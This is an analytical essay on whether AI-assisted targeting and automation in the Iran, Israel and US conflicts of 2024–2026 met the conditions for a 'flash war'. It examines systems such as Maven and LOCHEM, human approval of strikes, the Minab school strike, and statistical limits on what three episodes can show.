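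Israel took days or weeks to reply in 2024, whereas in June 2026 both sides struck, replied and stopped within about a day. Leaders managed to stop with much less time, though they still had hours rather than minutes. Iran was also defending an ally rather than answering an attack on its own territory or officials, which Al Lawati sees as a sign that its new leaders accept more risk than Khamenei did. This change in Iran's motive is smaller than it looks, because its October 2024 attack was partly a response to the killing of Hezbollah's leader.

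Almost immediately afterward, a US Army helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz. An American official blamed an Iranian Shahed drone, but Iran said it had not targeted the helicopter deliberately. A drone boat rescued the crew, the United States bombed Iranian sites, and the two sides exchanged fire overnight. About a week later, the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. If Iran was telling the truth, this was an accidental escalation that leaders contained, helped by the crew's survival.

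### Fighting since July

The memorandum lasted three weeks. On 8 July, after Iran attacked three commercial ships in the strait, the United States hit about 80 targets in Iran, and the Guards responded by attacking US and allied bases. Trump declared the ceasefire "OVER!", but according to The Week's *Trump issues fresh warning as US demands Iran secure Strait of Hormuz* (2026), both governments were still avoiding a wider regional war.

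Nearly two weeks of nightly exchanges followed, and a ballistic missile killed American troops in Jordan. Trump then put off a much larger attack. One reason, according to New York Times reporting cited by Crissy (2026) in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, was that Iran's response might have used up too many of the remaining interceptors. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that outsiders cannot know whether the shortage was decisive. If it was, the shortage led Trump to hold back, whereas in June 2025 scarcity had given Israel a reason to attack Iran's launchers faster.

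Both sides kept signalling. The Jerusalem Post reports that in August the Guards sent Gulf states lists of the energy facilities they would hit if the United States attacked Iran's. But in July PBS reported airstrikes on Iran that nobody had claimed, while Iran was accusing Gulf states of helping the American war effort. A government that doesn't know who attacked it can't easily choose a proportionate reply, and may hit an uninvolved country.

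Politics accounts for much of the restraint since then. On 8 October Trump said there would be no strikes on Iran before the US midterm elections on 3 November. But on 2 November American forces carried out small strikes on Qeshm Island in the strait, calling them defensive, and Iran resumed drone attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait later that month. Iran also kept attacking merchant ships, hitting 17 tankers in November.

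The fighting since July has stayed well below the level of March, but unlike in 2024, neither side has treated any reply as the end of the exchange. Indirect talks have produced several proposals for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, including a phased deal that The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) described in September. In early December the strait was still dangerous for shipping, the US blockade of Iran's ports remained in place, and there was no ceasefire.

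## Which conditions for a flash war were present?

A flash war needs five conditions, and almost all of them were missing in April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025. The main exception was in June 2025, when Israel destroyed Iranian launchers before they could fire, so Iran risked losing more of them if it waited. Software also helped Israel choose targets that month, and it did far more for Israel and the United States in 2026. In both wars, though, people had already decided to attack.

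The conditions follow from the scenario in which two automated forces provoke each other before officers understand what is happening.

1. **Machines on both sides can launch attacks.** If a person must order each attack, the chain stops until that person acts.
2. **Each side's machines react to the other's.** Otherwise one mistake stays one mistake.
3. **Deciding is the slow step.** Weapons act so quickly that thinking takes up most of the delay, and a side that lets software decide gains a lot of time.
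4. **Waiting carries a heavy penalty.** A force that hesitates may lose its weapons or its chance to use them.
5. **Nobody can stop the chain.** No outside power can step in, and no natural pause gives leaders time to talk.

| Condition | April 2024 | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on both sides can launch attacks | No | No | No, but AI helped Israel choose targets |
| Each side's machines react to the other's | In one direction, in defence | In one direction, in defence | In one direction, in defence |
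| Deciding is the slow step | No | No | Only for Iranian crews about to fire |
| Waiting carries a heavy penalty | No | No | Yes for Iran, no for Israel |
| Nobody can stop the chain | No, Biden pressed Israel to wait | No, Israel took 25 days to reply | No, Trump made Israel cut short its last strike |

The answers in the last row are less secure than they look. Biden and Trump had time to intervene because an Israeli strike on Iran takes hours. A president could not intervene in a chain of escalation that lasted seconds, however much influence he had.

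The second row could also change. Israel's defences reacted to Iranian missiles, but no Iranian machine reacted to the interceptors. By 2026 Israel had also automated part of its counterattack. Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that the Israeli air force used a system called Tashan to identify launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fired, so that forces could destroy them. This is about half of a flash-war loop, because an Iranian launch triggers Israeli software that identifies a target in Iran. To complete the loop, Iran would need a system that fired automatically whenever it lost a launcher, and there is no sign that it had one.

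### AI and target selection in June 2025

An intelligence officer who helped choose Israel's targets described the work in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), which draws on interviews with ten current and former Israeli officials. From October 2024, he said, AI helped his colleagues quickly sift the data they had collected. They sorted possible targets into categories, including leadership, military, civilian and infrastructure, and chose those they considered a threat to Israel. His own task was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time.

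Israel attacked eight months after that work began, so officers had plenty of time to check the results. Netanyahu chose the day of the attack and notified Trump beforehand. The officer did not say how many targets the software had suggested or how often his colleagues rejected them.

Some of the weapons were also partly autonomous. Mossad agents had smuggled small armed drones into Iran and placed them near air defence sites. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* explains that autonomous navigation lets planners coordinate hundreds of aim points over great distances. But if a drone navigates itself to a point on a planner's list, the planner has still chosen the target. The drone would meet the first condition only if it could pick a new target in response to something Iran did.

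Officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) said Israel redirected missiles in flight as Iranian commanders moved. They gave the example of Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Revolutionary Guards' missile force and had gone from an office to a nearby apartment. Euronews' sources said instead that he died in an underground bunker with at least seven other members of the Guards. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and both come from officials with an interest in making Israeli intelligence look formidable. Even if the Inquirer's version is right, Israel had already decided to kill Hajizadeh and was following him to a new location.

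### AI targeting in the 2026 war

The United States relied on the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system identifies possible targets, finds the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack. An officer can then choose a strike by clicking on a screen.

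Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Klare reports that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce a new list from damage reports within minutes. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, reporting that the model helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes.

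The pace was new. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the campaign. These figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared targets before the war. Ten teams sharing the review of all the first day's targets that day would have had about 14 minutes per target, and fifty teams would have had about 72.

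Israel's military used a planning system called LOCHEM. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands the unit that runs it, told The Jerusalem Post that it handled all the planning for attacks on Iran and helped set priorities for whole waves of strikes. Gathering the data for some decisions used to take days and now takes hours or minutes. He described a fixed order of steps: intelligence finds a target, planners prepare the strike, someone approves it, the air force attacks, and analysts assess the damage. Approval is still a separate step, though Beshi did not say who gives it or how long it takes.

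### Who approved the strikes

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. No published account contradicts these statements.

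RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds that the degree of human oversight is unclear. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses before Congress also warned in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

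The main test case is the attack on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200, most of them children. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, although part of it had become a school long before. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

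Officials told the New York Times in March that human error was more likely than new technology to be the cause. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both reports could be true, because software that uses an outdated record will repeat the record's error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that human reviewers using the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They could have found the error by comparing old and new satellite images, which showed added walls and a separate entrance.

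A person who approves a strike is no real check on the software if both depend on the same bad data. More time would have helped at Minab only if someone had used it to look for new evidence. The US military has since changed Maven so that it flags inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but Maven still cannot correct the databases.

A missile that hits an Iranian school, as at Minab, gives Iran a reason to retaliate, unlike a wasted interceptor. The United States was already fighting a large war when the Minab school was hit, but if Israel had made the same mistake during its small strike of 19 April 2024, Iran could hardly have played the attack down. An error in AI-assisted targeting could therefore turn a limited exchange into a larger one even if neither side automated its response and days passed between strikes.

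### Speeding up a war and starting one

Software that helps a military strike 1,000 targets in a day makes a war more intense once leaders have begun it, but there is no evidence in the published accounts that Maven or LOCHEM shortened the time Trump had to decide whether to start the 2026 war. American and Israeli officers had divided up the targets in long consultations beforehand, and Trump gave his order more than nine hours before the first strikes.

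They could still have affected his decision, because a president who believes AI will bring a quick victory has more reason to attack. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with success and were then surprised when Iran kept fighting. O'Connor writes that by July, Cooper was reporting that his forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets. Finding targets faster could not solve this shortage of useful ones.

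AI can also put leaders under time pressure by finding targets that will soon move. Israel used a classified AI platform to search intercepted data for clues to where Iran's leaders were. When it learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning, Israel and the United States changed the time of their opening attack. A government that could lose such a chance within hours has less time to reconsider, but Trump had already decided on war, and the new information changed only the timing of the attack. Israel had considered attacking the same group of leaders before the June 2025 war, but set the idea aside because it had agreed with the United States to put Iran's nuclear programme first.

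### When does a faster decision help?

A faster decision helps most when the weapon itself is fast. The time before a reply lands is roughly

time to decide + time for the weapon to arrive.

The table compares a person who takes ten minutes to decide with software that takes one second. The flight times for Iran and Israel come from the exchanges, and the others are round numbers for illustration.

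| Reply | Time to arrive | Total with a person deciding | Total with software deciding | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli jets flying to Iran | 2 hours | 130 minutes | 120 minutes | 8 percent |
| Ballistic missile from Iran to Israel | 12 minutes | 22 minutes | 12 minutes | 45 percent |
| Drone crossing 2 km at 100 km/h | 72 seconds | 11 minutes | 73 seconds | 89 percent |
| Anti-ship missile crossing 15 km at 1,000 km/h | 54 seconds | 11 minutes | 55 seconds | 92 percent |
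| Cyberattack already in place | 1 second | 10 minutes | 2 seconds | More than 99 percent |

Israel's leaders took five days to order their reply in April 2024. Software could have ordered it much sooner, though the jets would still have needed two hours to reach Iran. Israel would have gained little from striking earlier, because the radar it eventually hit was unlikely to move.

Acting faster helps only if the situation would change in the time saved. Iran could have saved ten of 22 minutes by automating its missiles, but this would have made little difference against a fixed target such as Nevatim air base. Speed matters more against launchers that drive away after firing, so Israel built Tashan to find them quickly. It matters most in interception, because a missile may land if the defender decides a few minutes late. Iran and Israel therefore had the strongest reason to automate defence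 and only a weak reason to automate the decision to attack each other.

The American campaign is a smaller example of the same thing. The Washington Institute reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The longer delay could be fatal for a crew flying towards an air defence battery.

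### Distance and the penalty for waiting

Israel is about 1,000 kilometres from western Iran and about 1,500 from Tehran, so neither army could overrun the other country before that country's government had time to deliberate. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and its conventional missiles could kill many people but could not destroy Israel's ability to strike back.

If Iran had possessed a nuclear weapon, waiting would have been far more frightening, because Israel would have had about ten minutes to decide whether a single incoming missile could destroy a city. Even then, retaliating before the missile landed would have made sense only if Israel expected to lose its own weapons. If they could survive, waiting would have done little military harm and would have protected Israel from retaliating against a false alarm.

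Iran did lose launchers by waiting in June 2025. Estimates of its launchers before and after the war suggest that it lost an average of roughly 6 or 7 percent of its original force each day. The losses were probably faster at first, since Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers within the first few days.

A loss of 6 or 7 percent a day is a strong reason to fire today instead of next week, but a weak reason to let a machine fire within seconds. A crew with its launcher in the open and an Israeli drone possibly overhead was under more pressure, but it already had its orders and the war had already begun. By 2026 Iran had dealt with the problem by giving commanders advance permission to fire, which requires no sophisticated software.

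Lair warns in his FPRI study that North Korea could respond to Iran's losses more dangerously, by dispersing its launchers early in a crisis and firing first. North Korea was already preparing for something like this. Its army received 250 launchers in 2024, enough to carry 1,000 short-range missiles, and it has been seeking airborne radars and reconnaissance satellites for early warning.

The United States and South Korea would see those launchers leave and could mistake a precaution for the start of an attack. They would then have a reason to strike before the missiles flew, as North Korea would have feared. This could happen even if people made every decision, but automation would make it worse if either side connected its early-warning sensors to its launchers to avoid losing the launchers.

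Lair has no evidence from inside North Korea, so he infers his forecast from the country's position. The reasoning fits China less well, because he thinks the United States probably could not hunt Chinese launchers as Israel hunted Iran's, which leaves China with less reason to fire early. American bases in the region are more exposed, and Lair recommends protecting them with more aircraft shelters, dispersed aircraft and quick runway repairs, mainly because these measures cost less than interceptors. They would also make waiting safer, because a commander who expects the aircraft to survive a first salvo does not have to launch them on a warning.

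### Drones, ships and cyberattacks

Drone swarms at close range meet several of the conditions better than missiles fired between Iran and Israel. Two forces a few kilometres apart can reach each other in about a minute, and drones still on the ground when the enemy arrives may never take off. The missing condition is permission for the drones to attack without a human decision. Ukrainian drone companies leave the final decision to a person, according to Air Force Times, partly because automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets when troops camouflage them. Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

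Those results give armies a practical reason to keep people involved, but that reason weakens as the software improves. Maven has changed a great deal since 2024, so it may now be much more accurate.

Warships at close range also have very little time to react. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour would cross it in two minutes and 20 seconds. American ships already have defences that can fire automatically. If both navies also had armed drone boats with permission to return fire, one mistaken shot could start a chain of return fire before either captain had reported it. A flash war is therefore more likely between Iran and the United States in the strait than between Iran and Israel in the airspace that separates them.

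Cyberattacks can take effect almost instantly at any distance, but preparing them has usually been slow. The Inquirer describes an earlier exchange between the two countries in which alleged Iranian attacks caused outages at Israeli water utilities and other sites. Israel then disrupted Tehran's traffic signals, closed petrol stations and stopped members of the Basij, a pro-government militia, from withdrawing cash. People chose each target, and Israel's hackers had to break into the systems beforehand, which took much longer than deciding to attack.

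AI agents could shorten that preparation. CNAS (2026) expects militaries to adopt agents for offensive cyber operations over the next few years. If an agent could find and exploit a weakness in minutes, human decisions would become the slowest step. A defender might then let its own agents attack the source of an intrusion, and a third party could provoke a war by making an attack appear to come from someone else. Unlike in a missile exchange, a country can sometimes slow a cyber exchange by disconnecting the systems under attack.

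### How much can three episodes show?

Three episodes without a flash war put only a weak limit on the risk. Suppose each episode has the same chance *p* of producing one, and the outcome of one does not affect the next. The chance that all three pass without a flash war is (1 − *p*)³. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

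Three episodes without a flash war are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 63 percent per episode. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true risk could be close to zero. Even at a risk of 20 percent, three such episodes in a row would happen about half the time.

| Episodes without a flash war | 95 percent upper bound on the risk per episode |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
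| 6 | 39 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | Just under 5 percent |

Adding the war of February to April 2026, the exchange of June 2026 and the nightly exchanges that July would bring the count to six. The bound falls below 5 percent only after 59 clean episodes. Each day of a longer war cannot count as a separate episode, because the leaders, weapons and plans carry over from the day before.

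Counting the thousands of interceptions as trials would make the upper bound misleadingly low. In the 2026 campaign alone, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), and treating each of those 6,600 weapons as a trial would lower the bound to about 0.05 percent. But each interception tests whether the defences can stop a weapon, not whether two automated forces will provoke each other. Interceptions in the same salvo also share software, crews and orders, so they are not independent. Similarly, trading programs had completed enormous numbers of trades safely before the crash of 6 May 2010, but those trades were very weak evidence of how the programs would interact under stress.

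The three episodes have the same weakness, because most of the conditions were absent. If one person thinks a crisis with all five conditions has a 30 percent chance of becoming a flash war, and another thinks the chance is 1 percent, they would learn little from this record. Had all five conditions been present every time, the chance of three episodes without a flash war would be 0.7³, or 34 percent, on the first view and 0.99³, or 97 percent, on the second. The record would then favour the second view by almost three to one. If the conditions were never all present, both people would have been certain that no flash war would occur, so the record favours neither view. If there was a one in ten chance each time that all five were present, the record favours the second view by only about 1.09 to one. Many more episodes of the same kind would lower the upper bound on the chance of a flash war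 in long-range missile exchanges, but would still reveal little about drone swarms.

### Did states choose not to automate attack?

A sceptic can reply that the missing conditions are evidence against the flash-war argument. According to that argument, competition will push militaries into handing attacks to machines. Iran and Israel were bitter enemies under real pressure, and Israel had some of the most advanced military software in the world. Israel automated much of its defence and sped up its target selection, but its prime minister still ordered the attacks. The United States still required commanders' approval even at 1,000 targets a day, and Ukraine's drone makers have left the final decision to people during a war for national survival. On this view, a flash war has not happened because governments do not want to give up control, and there is no reason to expect that to change.

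Horowitz's point that leaders dislike limiting their own options supports this reply. So does the need for both sides to automate. If two rivals each had a 20 percent chance of giving machines authority to attack, and they decided independently, the chance that both would do so would be 4 percent. The true figure would be higher, because once one side automates its attacks, the other has a much stronger reason to follow.

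The reply is most convincing about Ukraine, where people still make the decisions even though faster ones could save soldiers' lives. It is weaker about Iran and Israel, because the distance between them let political leaders keep control at little disadvantage. Netanyahu lost almost nothing by taking five days to respond in April 2024. His delay doesn't show that a government would keep control when a few seconds could determine whether its drones or ships survive.

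Policy has also moved quickly since June 2025. Israel's military set up an AI division in December 2025, partly because of lessons from the war, CTech reports. By the 2026 war it was using AI agents in classified systems, according to Ynet. Klare writes that the Pentagon barred Anthropic from providing services to the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that it recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. The dispute suggests that American officials want to keep the option of letting machines start attacks, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to do so.
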